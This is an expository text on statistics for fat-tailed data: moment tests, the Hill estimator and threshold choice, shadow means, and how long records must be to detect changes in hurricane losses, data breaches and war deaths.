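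These shares rule out a Gaussian, but they are weaker evidence that the kurtosis is infinite. If the roughly 14,000 trading days were independent draws from a Student-t with α = 3, the largest day's share would be 79% or more about 12% of the time, compared with about 1% for α = 5, where the true kurtosis is 9. The 1987 crash therefore favours the fatter tail, but not conclusively. The DAX's 20% would be unremarkable for α = 5.

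### The maximum-to-sum plot

The same ratio, followed as the data accumulate, gives a graphical test of whether the p-th moment exists:

R_n(p) = max(|X_1|^p, …, |X_n|^p) / (|X_1|^p + … + |X_n|^p).

Let R_n(p) be the largest of the n values |X_i|^p divided by their sum. If E|X|^p is finite, R_n(p) goes to zero with probability 1 as n grows, by the law of large numbers. If the tail exponent α is below p, the largest term stays comparable to the sum. For α = 3 and p = 4, the sum is on average only about four times its largest term, however large n is. The analyst plots R_n(p) against n for p = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each curve drifts down between new maximum values and jumps when one arrives.

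For about 16,000 daily S&P 500 returns, Taleb found that the fourth-power curve did not settle towards zero, and concluded that the fourth moment does not exist. But the curve could look the same if the moment exists and the ratio converges to zero slowly. For a Student-t with α = 5, the fourth-power ratio falls only like n^(−1/5) and is still around 10% after 16,000 observations, compared with 0.5% for a Gaussian.

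The plot can also be falsely reassuring. Taleb reports that the kurtosis of changes in weekly US jobless claims was 8 until one observation in April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, raised it above 550. If the curve had come down by 2019, that would have shown only that no such week had occurred yet.

### Concentration measures

Unlike the sample mean, measures of inequality estimated from fat-tailed data are too low on average. A share of the total can't exceed 100%, so the few samples that overestimate it don't do so by enough to offset the many that underestimate it.

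The Gini coefficient is the expected difference between two randomly chosen people's wealth, divided by twice the mean. It runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1, and for a Pareto distribution it equals 1/(2α − 1). Fontanari, Taleb and Cirillo (2017), in *Gini estimation under infinite variance*, simulated Pareto data with α = 1.1, for which the true value is 0.833. The usual sample formula averaged 0.711 with 1,000 observations and only 0.802 with 10 million. The formula can also be biased without fat tails. *On the bias of the Gini estimator* (2025) derives the bias for two distributions of counts, the Poisson and the geometric, and shows that it vanishes for the gamma family, which includes the exponential.

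The share held by the richest 1% is even harder to estimate. At α = 1.1 the true share is 0.01^((α−1)/α), or 66%. In *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, Taleb and Douady (2014) found that the average estimate was 41% with samples of 1,000, 58% with samples of a million and 61% with samples of 100 million. A larger population or a more complete survey can therefore make concentration seem to rise when the distribution has not changed. For the same reason, the average of several countries' top shares tends to be lower than the top share of the countries combined.

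Fontanari and colleagues recommend estimating α first and calculating the Gini coefficient from it. In their simulations with 1,000 observations, this removed almost all the bias. But the simulated data were exactly Pareto, whereas real data usually follow a power law only in the tail, if at all.

### The Hill estimator

If X is Pareto above a threshold u, then for values above it

P(log(X/u) > t) = P(X > u·e^t) = e^(−αt).

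The logarithm of X/u is therefore exponential with mean 1/α. Taking logarithms turns a fat tail into a thin one, whose average is easy to estimate. The estimator that Bruce Hill published in 1975 averages the k log excesses and inverts the result:

α̂ = k / [log(X_1/u) + … + log(X_k/u)].

An exponential variable's standard deviation equals its mean, so an average of k of them has a relative error of 1/√k. The standard error of α̂ is therefore about α/√k. With α = 3 and 100 values above the threshold, the standard error is 0.3 and a 95% interval runs from about 2.4 to 3.6.

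The error in an estimate of the tail exponent α shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of tail values used, but k is usually a small part of the sample. If the true α is 1.1, it takes about 465 tail values to show that α exceeds 1 and the mean therefore exists. If those values are the top 5% of the data, the full sample must have about 9,300 observations. Showing that the variance exists when α is 2.2 takes the same number.

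Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, suggest a minimum of 50 tail values for reliable estimates. At that size the estimator's bias is small, but its standard error is still 14% of α. They also tested the older practice of fitting a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic axes. For 10,000 simulated values with a tail exponent of 1.5 (they quote the density exponent, 2.5), two versions of this method gave tail exponents of 0.39 and 0.19, while the Hill formula gave 1.50. The margins of error reported for the line fits did not indicate a problem.

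### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold includes values that don't yet follow the power law, and a high one leaves few values to average. For 10,000 observations from a Student-t with α = 3, using absolute values, the Hill estimate centres on these figures:

| Values used | Typical estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| largest 10% | 2.45 | 0.08 |
| largest 5% | 2.66 | 0.12 |
| largest 1% | 2.88 | 0.29 |

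The most precise estimate is the most misleading, because its 95% interval excludes the true value of 3. The formula α/√k measures only random error, not the error caused by a badly chosen threshold.

Clauset and colleagues choose the threshold that minimizes the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data above it and that of the fitted power law. In a test they designed to be difficult, this gave good results with about 1,000 or more values in the tail. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, reviewed more than 40 such procedures and found that none was clearly best in their simulations. Formulas for the best threshold exist, but they depend on how quickly the distribution approaches its power law, which is even harder to estimate than α.

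On 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua, the procedures that fit a general extreme-value tail gave thresholds from 14 millimetres, which kept 663 values, to 53 millimetres, which kept 34. The estimated tail exponent α ranged from about 14 down to 4, yet the estimated 100-year rainfall stayed between 108 and 125 millimetres. Belzile and Davison therefore judged procedures by how well they estimate a high quantile, not by α. This is sensible for an engineer who needs that quantile, but it does not help someone who needs to know which moments exist.

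One of the newest general methods in their comparison, published by Collings and colleagues in 2025, did reasonably well. Papers from later in 2026 address more specialised problems. *Statistics of multivariate extremes under random censoring* (2026) chooses k by checking whether the estimate at each candidate k differs from those at smaller k by more than a fixed multiple of its standard deviation. *Neyman Orthogonalized Specification Tests for Conditional Tail Index Models* (2026) deals with tail exponents that vary with other measured quantities. It lowers the threshold to gain data while keeping the estimated bias small relative to the test's critical values. Both rules still need enough values in the part of the tail that follows a power law.

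### Infinite variance that looks finite

For some distributions, the power-law part of the tail begins extremely far out. In *Levy-stable distributions revisited*, Weron (2001) simulated 10,000 values from a symmetric stable distribution with α = 1.8, whose variance is infinite. The Hill estimate of the tail exponent levelled off at about 2.85, which would normally count as evidence of a finite variance. It came close to 1.8 only when Weron used fewer than 50 of the largest values. For α = 1.95 the estimates were 4.4 to 4.6, and no choice of how many of the largest values to use gave the right answer.

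A stable distribution with α near 2 looks almost Gaussian over most of its range. It falls more steeply between the Gaussian-like centre and the true power-law tail, and a sample of 10,000 mostly covers that stretch. Even with a million values at α = 1.8, good estimates came only from the largest few hundred. A low threshold makes the tail look too thin, whereas with a Student-t it makes the tail look too fat.

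The threshold method of Clauset and colleagues has the same problem. *On the scaling of the distribution of daily price fluctuations* (2011) applied it to 2,502 simulated stable values with α = 1.7 and obtained 2.14. So an estimate near 3 from a few thousand returns is compatible with either a finite or an infinite variance. A Student-t with α = 3, which has finite variance, gives similar estimates, so such an estimate doesn't favour infinite variance. *Exploiting tail shape biases to discriminate between stable and student t alternatives* (de Vries and Sun, 2018) used the differing biases to distinguish stable from Student-t distributions.

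### Power law or exponential?

The tail may not be a power law. A common check is to plot the mean excess, the average amount by which values above a threshold exceed it, against the threshold. The plot is flat for an exponential tail and rises with slope 1/(α − 1) for a power law with α above 1. The points at the right-hand end, where the difference matters most, are averages of only a few values.

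Heyde and Kou (2004) examined why it is so difficult to separate exponential from power-law tails with popular methods, and concluded that clear discrimination needs particularly large samples. For example, the absolute value of a Student-t variable with α = 4 has a mean and standard deviation of 1, as does a standard exponential. In a sample of 500, the expected number of values above 5 is 3.7 for the Student-t and 3.4 for the exponential. The ratio is much larger above 10, where the expected numbers are 0.28 and 0.02, but most samples from either distribution contain no such value.

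*Methods to distinguish between polynomial and exponential tails* (2011) measured how often eight tests at the 5% level reject the exponential for Student-t data. With 500 observations and four degrees of freedom, the best test did so 48% of the time. With three degrees of freedom, the best rate was 78%, rising to 95% with 1,000 observations. The tests also often rejected the exponential at ten degrees of freedom, where the Student-t is closer to a Gaussian than to an exponential, so rejection alone is not evidence of a fatter tail.

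### The lognormal alternative

The lognormal is harder still to exclude, because its tail can resemble a power law over a wide range. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values above 15 from each of a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and all three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes. They recommend simulating many samples from the fitted power law to check whether the real data lie unusually far from the fit, then comparing the power law's likelihood with those of alternative distributions. When they applied this procedure to 24 datasets that researchers had described as power laws, they ruled out the power law for some and found it consistent with others.

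Their lognormal has a σ of 2 on the logarithmic scale. Its local tail exponent, the steepness of the curve on logarithmic axes, rises from 0.85 at the threshold of 15 to about 1.7 near 600, where the largest of 100 values typically lies. The Hill estimator averages over this bend and gives about 1.03 in a large sample. A Pareto tail with that exponent would have a mean above 500, but the true mean of the lognormal values above 15 is 69. With 100 values the standard error is 0.1, so many samples would give an exponent below 1, which implies an infinite mean.

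### The shadow mean

When losses have a physical limit, their mean is finite, even if an estimated α near or below 1 would imply an infinite one. The shadow mean is the finite mean implied by the fitted tail and that limit. Taleb and the statistician Pasquale Cirillo developed the method and have applied it to war deaths, among other losses.

The analyst fits α to the values above a threshold u, sets an upper limit H, such as the population at risk, and calculates the mean from the fitted curve instead of averaging the observed values. If any loss beyond H counts as exactly H, the mean of the losses above u is

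u·[1 + (1 − (H/u)^(1−α))/(α − 1)],

or u·[1 + log(H/u)] when α = 1. Losses below u are common enough for an ordinary average, and the analyst combines the two in proportion to their frequency. Taleb and Cirillo handle the limit more smoothly. They replace each loss y by

z = u − H·log((H − y)/(H − u)),

which hardly changes losses far below H but stretches H itself to infinity. They fit an unbounded tail to z and then convert back. For the cases below with H a million times u, this lowers the answer by less than 10%.

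The table gives the shadow mean of losses above the threshold, in multiples of u.

| α | H = 100,000·u | H = 1,000,000·u | H = 10,000,000·u | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 46 | 75 | 122 | infinite |
| 0.9 | 23 | 31 | 41 | infinite |
| 1.0 | 12.5 | 14.8 | 17.1 | infinite |
| 1.1 | 7.8 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 11 |
| 1.2 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 6 |

With α = 1 and a limit of a million times u, a typical sample of 100 losses has a mean of about 6u, less than half the true mean of 14.8u. The shadow mean corrects this shortfall if α is right. But if α is estimated as 1.0 from 100 values, its 95% interval is about 0.8 to 1.2, and the shadow mean falls from 75u to 5.7u across that interval. Even with 1,000 tail values, more than most records of disasters contain, the shadow mean still ranges from 10u to 23u. The limit matters much less than α, since at α = 1 a limit ten times higher raises the mean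 by about 16%.

Errors in α don't cancel either. If α is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2, the expected shadow mean is 40, nearly three times the value at α = 1. Taleb and Douady find the same asymmetry in top shares and report that a standard error of 0.3 in α raises the top 1%'s share by 0.25. That figure is about right when α is near 1.3, but the rise is only 0.08 when α is 1.5.

The method also assumes that the power law continues up to H. *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world* (2010) points out that the upper limit rarely appears in the data. The part of the tail just below it rarely appears either. For the lognormal with a fitted exponent of 1.03, a limit of a million times the threshold gives a shadow mean of about 185. This is far better than the unlimited Pareto's figure, but still 2.7 times the true mean of 69.

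## How long a record it takes to tell whether a risk has changed

All the estimates so far assume a stationary process, one whose rules do not change over time, so any trend in its output is due to chance. People who study wars, storms or cyberattacks often want to know whether the risk has in fact risen or fallen. It is easier to test for a change in the number of events than in their sizes, because a single huge event cannot dominate a count. But large events are so rare that even a change in their number can take centuries to detect.

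### Quiet periods

Suppose that large events arrive independently at a constant rate of λ a year. The number in T years then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λT, and the probability of seeing none is e^(−λT). After a complete absence, an analyst can reject "no change" at the 5% level once

e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, or λT ≥ ln 20 ≈ 3.0.

To suggest that a risk has fallen, the event's absence has to last three times the average wait between events, which is 150 years for an event that comes once in 50 years on average. If the risk hasn't changed, an absence of 70 years still has a probability of 25%.

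This calculation assumes that the analyst knows the old rate. Suppose the analyst has to estimate it from a record of three events in 150 years, which is followed by T quiet years. If the rate has not changed, the probability that all three events fall in the first 150 years is (150/(150 + T))³, which drops to 5% only when T reaches 257. The calculation also assumes that the analyst did not choose the period because it was quiet. In a record with 20 gaps between events, the longest gap exceeds three times the average waiting time 64% of the time.

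### Partial changes

If the rate halves instead of falling to zero, three average waiting times pass without an event only 22% of the time (e^(−1.5)), so the test usually misses the change. Counting events over a longer period works better. Let m be the number of events expected at the old rate. The count has a standard deviation of √m, so a one-sided 5% test rejects "no change" when the count is below m − 1.645√m. If the rate has halved, the count averages m/2 with a standard deviation of √(m/2), and 80% of the time it is below m/2 + 0.842√(m/2). The test therefore has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change, when these two limits coincide:

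m/2 = √m·(1.645 + 0.842·√½), so √m ≈ 4.48 and m ≈ 20.

Twenty expected events take 1,000 years if one comes every 50 years. An exact Poisson calculation gives 19.4 events instead of 20. For a change that multiplies the rate by r, the same steps give

√m = (1.645 + 0.842·√r)/|1 − r|.

| Change in the rate | Events expected at the old rate | Once-in-50-years event | Once-in-5-years event |
|---|---|---|---|
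| Stops entirely (exact) | 3 | 150 years | 15 years |
| Falls by half | 20 | 1,000 years | 100 years |
| Falls by a quarter | 90 | 4,500 years | 450 years |
| Rises by half | 29 | 1,400 years | 140 years |
| Doubles | 8 | 400 years | 40 years |

These figures again assume that the old rate is known. If both rates are unknown and the two periods are equally long, detecting a halving requires each period to be long enough to expect about 36 events at the old rate, or 1,800 years before the change and 1,800 after it. Clustering lengthens the wait further. If the variance of the count is twice its mean, detecting any partial change in the table takes twice as many events.

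### Comparing averages before and after a date

Sizes are harder to compare than counts, because the difference between two averages depends heavily on which period contains the largest event. For example, a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and a minimum of 1 has a true mean of 3. If 100 losses are drawn from it and split into an earlier and a later 50, the largest loss exceeds 97 in one record out of ten. That loss adds at least 1.9 to the average of its half, which is nearly two thirds of the true mean. In half of these records it falls in the later 50, and the risk seems to have risen sharply.

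When α is below 1, longer periods do not help at all. In the limit of many losses, the probability that one period's total is more than r times that of another equally long period is

[π/2 − arctan((r^α + cos πα)/sin πα)]/(πα).

For α = 0.7, the larger total is at least twice the smaller in 60% of comparisons and at least ten times the smaller in 16%, even though the process has not changed.

Shuffling the record offers some protection against false alarms. If the losses are i.i.d., every ordering is equally likely, so an analyst can shuffle them many times and count how often the difference between the two halves is as large as in the real record. But this test has little power when one loss dominates the total, because the difference then depends mostly on which half contains that loss, and chance alone is equally likely to put it in either.

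Choosing the dividing date after looking at the data makes false alarms more common. Suppose an analyst tries every date in the middle 70% of a long record and reports the one with the largest difference between the periods before and after it. Even with Gaussian data and no change, a nominal 5% test finds a "significant" change about 40% of the time. To bring the error rate back to 5%, the difference has to exceed about 2.97 standard errors instead of 1.96. Choosing the starting date can have the same effect. AEI's *U.S. Hurricane Overview 2024* points out that the 1970s were the quietest period for Atlantic hurricanes in 125 years, so a trend line that starts in 1970 tends to slope upwards.

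### Growth without change

A stationary process can also produce an average that keeps rising. The largest of n fat-tailed losses is typically of order n^(1/α). For α below 1, the other losses add up to an amount of the same order, so the total also grows like n^(1/α) and the average like n^(1/α − 1). At α = 0.7, doubling the length of the record multiplies the typical average by 2^0.43, an increase of about 35%, and a record ten times as long has a typical average about 2.7 times as high.

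Earthquakes are a physical example. Each additional unit of magnitude makes an earthquake about ten times rarer and multiplies its seismic moment, a measure of its size, by 10^1.5, or about 32. The tail exponent of the moment is therefore 1/1.5, or 2/3, so doubling the length of a catalogue raises the typical average moment by 41%, until the catalogue is long enough to contain earthquakes near the physical maximum.

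The running average tends to rise even though the losses themselves have no trend. The last ten years of such a record are as likely to be better than the first ten as worse, and if we reverse the record, the running average still tends to rise. Cooke and Nieboer found a rising running average in US property damage from natural disasters between 2000 and 2008, and redrew it with the same losses in three random orders. The curves differed so much that they advised against drawing firm conclusions from any single plot. They also write that the average fails to converge when α is between 1 and 2, which is wrong. It does converge, but slowly and usually from below, which can also look like a trend.

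### US hurricane losses

To compare hurricanes from different years, researchers normalize the losses by estimating what each storm would cost if it struck today. *Normalized Hurricane Damage in the United States* (Muller, Mooney and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the $3 billion cost of Hurricane Alicia in 1983 by 2.48 for inflation, 2.07 for growth in wealth per person and 1.87 for growth in the local population, which gives $28.8 billion in 2022.

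In 2011 Ryan Crompton, Roger Pielke Jr. and John McAneney estimated how long climate change would take to become detectable in losses from Atlantic storms. They used projections from Bender and colleagues (2010), in which the average of 18 climate models had fewer storms overall but 81% more in the two strongest categories by 2100. They combined these with a loss distribution based on 106 years of normalized losses to simulate future loss records. Pielke (2011) reported in *Signals of Anthropogenic Climate Change in Disaster Data* that a trend emerged after 260 years for the 18-model average, by which time expected damage had more than doubled. For the individual models, it took between 120 and 550 years.

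A rough formula explains why these times are so long. If annual losses have a standard deviation of σ and rise by b a year, the fitted slope over T years has a standard error of about σ·√12/T^(3/2). The slope comes out positive 95% of the time once b is 1.645 times that error, so

T ≈ (5.7·σ/b)^(2/3).

If average losses double over 260 years, they rise each year by about 0.4% of the starting average. The formula gives 260 years as the time needed to detect this trend if σ is about three times the starting average, which is plausible when most losses come from a few storms. A trend half as steep takes 1.6 times as long to detect.

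Emanuel (2011), in *Global Warming Effects on U.S. Hurricane Damage*, criticised the method for assuming that storms reaching land would change in the same proportion as all Atlantic storms, which ignores shifts in their tracks. He also criticised it for sorting storms into five categories, which misses any strengthening within the top one because that category has no upper limit. Emanuel simulated thousands of storms from each of four climate models and ran them over a map of insured property. For each model, he built 1,000 damage records, each 100 years long. In three of the models, an upward trend emerged after 40, 113 and 170 years (the two longer times required extending the records). In the fourth, damage fell slightly, and no trend emerged within 200 years.

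Pielke, in *It's Later Than You Think*, describes Emanuel's results as a confirmation. The two agree that detection usually takes more than a century, but Emanuel drew a different practical conclusion. In his simulations, the probability distributions of accumulated damage with and without warming separated appreciably in as little as 25 years. Someone insuring or building houses for the next few decades would want to account for that shift, even though a single observed record could not show it.

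Both results depend on the projected change. Pielke notes that the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, projects almost no change in the global number of the strongest storms at 2°C of warming. A change that small would be practically undetectable. However, the projection is not specific to the Atlantic.

### Is there already a trend?

Willoughby, Hernandez and Pinnock (2024), in *Trends in U.S. Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Damage, 1900–2022*, fitted an exponential curve to normalized losses added up over five-year periods. The losses grew by 1.06% a year, or by a factor of 3.6 over the whole record, with a p-value of 0.059. An earlier version that ended in 2021 had a p-value of 0.092, so adding a single year, which included Hurricane Ian, lowered the p-value noticeably. Willoughby and colleagues interpret their result as a 1-in-17 probability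 that the growth is due to chance, but a p-value is instead the probability of seeing a trend at least this strong if the real trend is zero.

How the losses are grouped matters even more. When Willoughby and colleagues fitted individual storms instead of five-year totals, normalized damage *fell* by about 1% a year. They attribute the fall mainly to small storms missing from the early records. Including such storms in later years lowers the typical loss but hardly affects the totals. Grinsted, Ditlevsen and Madsen (2015), in *Trends in normalized US hurricane damages*, argue that ordinary least-squares fitting is unsuitable for such skewed losses, and report a strong climatic trend from a different analysis.

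Willoughby and colleagues' strongest evidence is that ten of the 20 costliest storms since 1900 struck in the 23 years from 2000 to 2022. If such storms were equally likely in every year, the probability of ten or more in that period would be 0.002. But the researchers chose the year 2000 after looking at the data, as a compromise between 1995, when the Atlantic entered a warm phase that favours hurricanes, and 2004, when a run of damaging storms began. Using either of those years instead hardly changes the result. If we allow for the fact that they could have chosen any date in the middle 70% of the record, the p-value rises from 0.002 to roughly 0.03.

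The warm phase is a more serious complication. Eight of the 20 storms struck during 44 warm-phase years of the twentieth century. Comparing those 44 years directly with the 23 recent ones gives a p-value of about 0.05, before adjusting for the choice of date. The storms also cluster, with two of the 20 striking in each of three recent years, so the real uncertainty is larger than these tests imply.

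The data are also disputed. In *We Found an Excel File Online*, Pielke (2024) rejects the dataset as a fake and favours one he and others published in 2018. Willoughby and colleagues point out that the 2018 dataset contains 39 storms with a normalized loss but no recorded original loss. It also puts Hurricane Katrina at $82 billion, compared with the National Hurricane Center's estimate of $125 billion. In their *Reply to Pielke (2025)*, they repeated the analysis with the 2018 data. The costliest storms still became significantly more frequent, but the growth in total losses, about 0.6% a year, was not significant.

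The data behind that last result show no detectable trend, but they don't establish that losses stayed constant. The 2024 paper gives a growth rate of 0.656% a year for the 2018 data, with a p-value of 0.23. If that p-value is two-sided, the 95% interval for the growth rate runs from about −0.4% to 1.8% a year. Over 122 years, that range covers everything from a fall of about 40% to an eightfold rise.

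Muller and colleagues declined to fit a trend line to their dataset. Before 1980, damage estimates combined Red Cross figures, insurance claims and press reports in ways that varied from storm to storm, while later estimates come from more detailed reporting. A longer record reduces chance error, but not the error from a change in how people measured damage.

### Data breaches

In the years before 2015, security companies reported steep rises in the theft and loss of personal data. In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) tested whether the problem was growing, using a public list of US data breaches from January 2005 to September 2015. They analysed the 2,253 breaches with a known number of exposed records and treated malicious breaches, such as hacking, separately from negligent ones, such as lost laptops.

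The sizes of malicious breaches followed a lognormal distribution. Edwards and colleagues tested whether its centre stayed constant, changed in a straight line over time, or followed a more complicated curve. They compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each extra parameter. The constant gave the best score for both types of breach, and also when they applied the same method to the number of breaches per day. They also found no trend among breaches of at least 500,000 records.

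The reported rises came from comparing yearly totals. The security company Symantec announced that exposed records had grown by 493% from 2012 to 2013. A later correction to a single breach, from 200 million records to 3.1 million, reduced the growth to 282%. Edwards and colleagues simulated their model, in which the risk stays constant, and found that the total rose by that much in 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons.

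Such jumps are unsurprising under the fitted distribution. The median malicious breach exposed 3,141 records, but σ on the logarithmic scale is about 3.3, which implies a mean of about 680,000. An average needs about 216 breaches to settle, by the threshold of e^(σ²/2) from the work on importance sampling. At about 73 malicious breaches a year, that takes about three years.

Symantec also reported that the number of breaches had risen by 62%. Edwards and colleagues similarly write that a rise of this size occurred in 14.0% of their simulated comparisons, but this is hard to reconcile with their own model. If days are independent and follow the fitted daily rates, the yearly number of malicious breaches varies by only about 13%, and a 62% rise should occur less than 1% of the time. A rise that large in the number of breaches would be good evidence of a change, unlike a jump in the total number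 of records.

With 781 malicious breaches over 10.7 years, the standard error of a yearly trend in the logarithm of breach size is about 0.038. The typical breach would have to grow by about 14% a year, quadrupling over the record, for the information criterion to select a rising line 80% of the time. A rise of 60% to 70% over the decade in the number of malicious breaches would be detected as often. The study is therefore good evidence against the explosive growth claimed in the headlines, but it could easily have missed a doubling in the typical size.

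Edwards and colleagues also acknowledge that many breaches go unreported, that their model fits less well above a million records, and that their smooth curves would not capture a sudden recent jump. They estimated a 16.2% chance of a breach of at least 130 million records by September 2018. In September 2016 Yahoo disclosed the theft of data from 500 million accounts, and three months later it disclosed another theft, from a billion accounts. The fitted curve implied about a 3% chance of even one malicious breach of 500 million or more in those three years. Either the lognormal tail was too thin or the risk had changed, and two events at one company are too few to tell which.

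### Evidence that arrives sooner

Failing to detect a change is weak evidence that nothing changed unless the test was likely to detect one. Consider the test that rejects "no change" only if no events occur for three times the original average waiting time. It fails to reject 78% of the time if the rate has halved and 95% of the time if the rate has stayed the same. A negative result therefore multiplies the odds of "no change" against a halving by only 0.95/0.78, or about 1.2. If the test had 80% power to detect a halving, the factor would be 0.95/0.20, or almost 5.

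A change can be detected much sooner in smaller events, because there are more of them. If detecting a halving in the frequency of once-in-50-years events takes 1,000 years, detecting the same change in once-in-5-years events takes 100. This helps in judging the risk of large events only if small and large events change together, which they may not. In Bender and colleagues' projections, the total number of Atlantic storms falls while the number of the strongest rises, so a count of all storms would wrongly suggest that the strongest were becoming rarer.

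Physical measurements avoid some of the noise in losses. A storm's cost depends on where it comes ashore and what is built there, but its wind speed can be measured over the open ocean. Bender and colleagues estimated that detecting their projected increase in the strongest storms would take 60 years or more using storm records, compared with the 260 years that Crompton and colleagues found for losses. Tom Knutson, a meteorologist who worked on the projections, told a reporter that for a climate signal in hurricanes, "damage is not the first place to go to look for it."

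Sometimes a known cause is enough to show that a risk has changed, even without a long record. After the hurricane of 1900 destroyed much of Galveston, Texas, the city built a seawall, which it raised and strengthened after another hurricane in 1915. Engineers could work out from the wall's height which storm surges it would stop, so they did not have to wait for several more great hurricanes to learn that the risk of flooding had fallen.

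## Have wars become less deadly since 1945?

No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as either World War, and in 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis named the period the "long peace". He meant that the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided fighting each other directly, not that wars had stopped. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker made the broader argument that a person's chance of dying violently has fallen greatly over the centuries. For war, his case rests mainly on the decades since 1945 and on a second decline after the Cold War. He measures the risk to an average person by dividing deaths by world population.

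Pinker acknowledges that war sizes have a fat tail. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, quotes a passage in which Pinker describes war sizes as a power law and calls extreme wars "extremely unlikely but not astronomically unlikely". Pinker's book also describes several rises and falls in European warfare between 1400 and 1945, not a steady fall. In 2016 Pinker and the economist Michael Spagat answered their statistical critics. According to *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020), the two argued that nobody can conclude that the risk stayed the same without comparing the periods just before and just after the Second World War. They also listed several qualitative changes that suggest a more peaceful world.

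### Clauset's stationary model

In the 1940s the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that war sizes follow a power law and that wars start at random at a constant rate. If both are true, the process is stationary. Clauset (2018) tested both ideas in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, using the Correlates of War data, a standard list of wars between recognised states with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The list contains 95 wars from 1823 to 2003, and a new one started every 1.91 years on average. The largest, the Second World War, has 16.6 million recorded battle deaths.

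For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths, Clauset estimated a density exponent of 1.53, or a tail exponent α of 0.53, with a standard error of 0.07. At this α, wars above a given size are only 3.4 times as common as wars above ten times that size, and the mean would be infinite if the number of people were unlimited. Neither the sizes of these wars nor the times between the starts of all 95 wars differed significantly from Richardson's model.

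Clauset called a war large if it was in the top quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There are 24 of these.

| Period | Large wars | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1913 | 9 | 10.1 years |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Clauset simulated alternative histories to test whether chance alone could produce such a pattern. In each one, he kept the 95 real starting years and drew every war's size at random, with replacement, from the 95 observed sizes. The risk never changes in these histories, yet 62% of them contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. About 11% contained a period as violent as 1914–1939, with ten or more large wars in 27 years. By this measure, neither the violent period nor the peace after it is unusual.

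Clauset then asked how long the peace would have to last to become statistically significant. He extended the simulated histories past 2003 at the old rate, and the real record at one large war every 12.8 years. The real record's running total fell below 95% of the simulated ones only after about another 100 years. The 2018 paper gives a range of 100 to 140 years.

The wait is so long partly because the running totals start in 1823, so the many large wars of 1914–1939 offset the shortage after 1940. The real total in 2003 was 24, the same as the simulated average, so in effect the test starts from zero that year. In the Nautilus interview *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset said that a model with more information, such as who was fighting, where and why, might shorten the wait.

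Clauset also compared power laws fitted separately to the wars before and after the end of the Second World War, as did the political scientist Bear Braumoeller in *Only the Dead* (2019). Neither found a statistically significant difference between the two exponents. But this test can reliably detect only a very large change. If the 51 wars split evenly between the two periods, α would have to rise from 0.53 to about 1.2 for a test at the 5% level to detect the difference 80% of the time. The share of these wars that reach the size of the Second World War would then fall from 1.6% to about 0.01%.

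### How the answer depends on the question

The 62% figure is the chance of a long peace *at some point* in 181 years, but Pinker and Spagat were asking about one particular period. If we fix the period at 1940–2003, the same counts give much lower probabilities.

| Event, if the risk never changed | Probability |
|---|---|
| Five or fewer large wars in some stretch of 64 years or more | 62% |
| Five or fewer of the 24 large wars in 1940–2003, if every year is equally likely | 10% |
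| Five or fewer large wars in 1940–2003, under Clauset's resampling rule | 5% |

The second row gives the result of a binomial test. The period 1940–2003 covers 64 of the 181 years, so it should contain 8.5 of the 24 large wars on average, and the chance of five or fewer is 9.8%. This is far below 62%, but not significant at the usual 5% level.

The third row applies Clauset's simulation, unchanged, to a different question. Of the 95 wars, 39 started in 1940 or later, and each has a 24 in 95 chance of being large. We would therefore expect almost ten large wars among them, and the chance of five or fewer is 4.8%.

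Most of the gap between 5% and 62% comes from the nineteenth century, when the list contains few wars. Only 24 started between 1829 and 1893, and in 41% of simulated histories five or fewer of those are large, which counts as a long peace. Many of the simulated peaces are therefore periods with few listed wars of any size, whereas the real one had many wars but few large ones.

The 5% can't be taken at face value either, because scholars noticed the peace before they tested for it, which makes a false alarm more likely. But there are reasons to choose 1945 that don't come from the death counts, including nuclear weapons and the founding of the United Nations. The right probability depends on how far those reasons would have led scholars to choose 1945 in advance, which is a matter of historical judgement.

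The answer also depends on which periods are compared. In these data, large wars were about as rare before 1914 (one every 10.1 years) as after 1940 (one every 12.8 years), and 1914–1939 was the unusual period.

### Two thousand years of conflicts

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used a much longer record of 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. Unlike Clauset's, their figures include civilians, and the list includes civil wars and the mass killings of some dictatorships. Many of the death tolls are very uncertain. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, for example, run from 8 million to 36 million. Cirillo and Taleb re-estimated the tail many times, drawing each conflict's deaths from between its lowest and highest estimates or leaving some conflicts out, and the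 tail exponent hardly changed.

Cirillo and Taleb also expressed each death toll as a share of the world population at the time and scaled it up to the 2015 population of 7.2 billion. This raises the Second World War's toll from 73 million to 228 million, and the middle estimate for the An Lushan rebellion from 13 million to 389 million. The estimated α is 0.67 for the raw figures and 0.63 for the rescaled ones. Because both values imply an infinite mean, they calculated the shadow mean, with the world population as the upper limit on deaths.

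For conflicts with at least 145,000 rescaled deaths, they report a shadow mean of 36.9 million, compared with a sample mean of 17.7 million. The paper's introduction says that the shadow mean is at least 1.5 times the sample mean, while Taleb's later book says three times. The choice of threshold probably explains most of the difference, since the ratio in the paper falls from 2.88 for conflicts above 50,000 deaths to 2.08 above 145,000 and 1.85 above a million.

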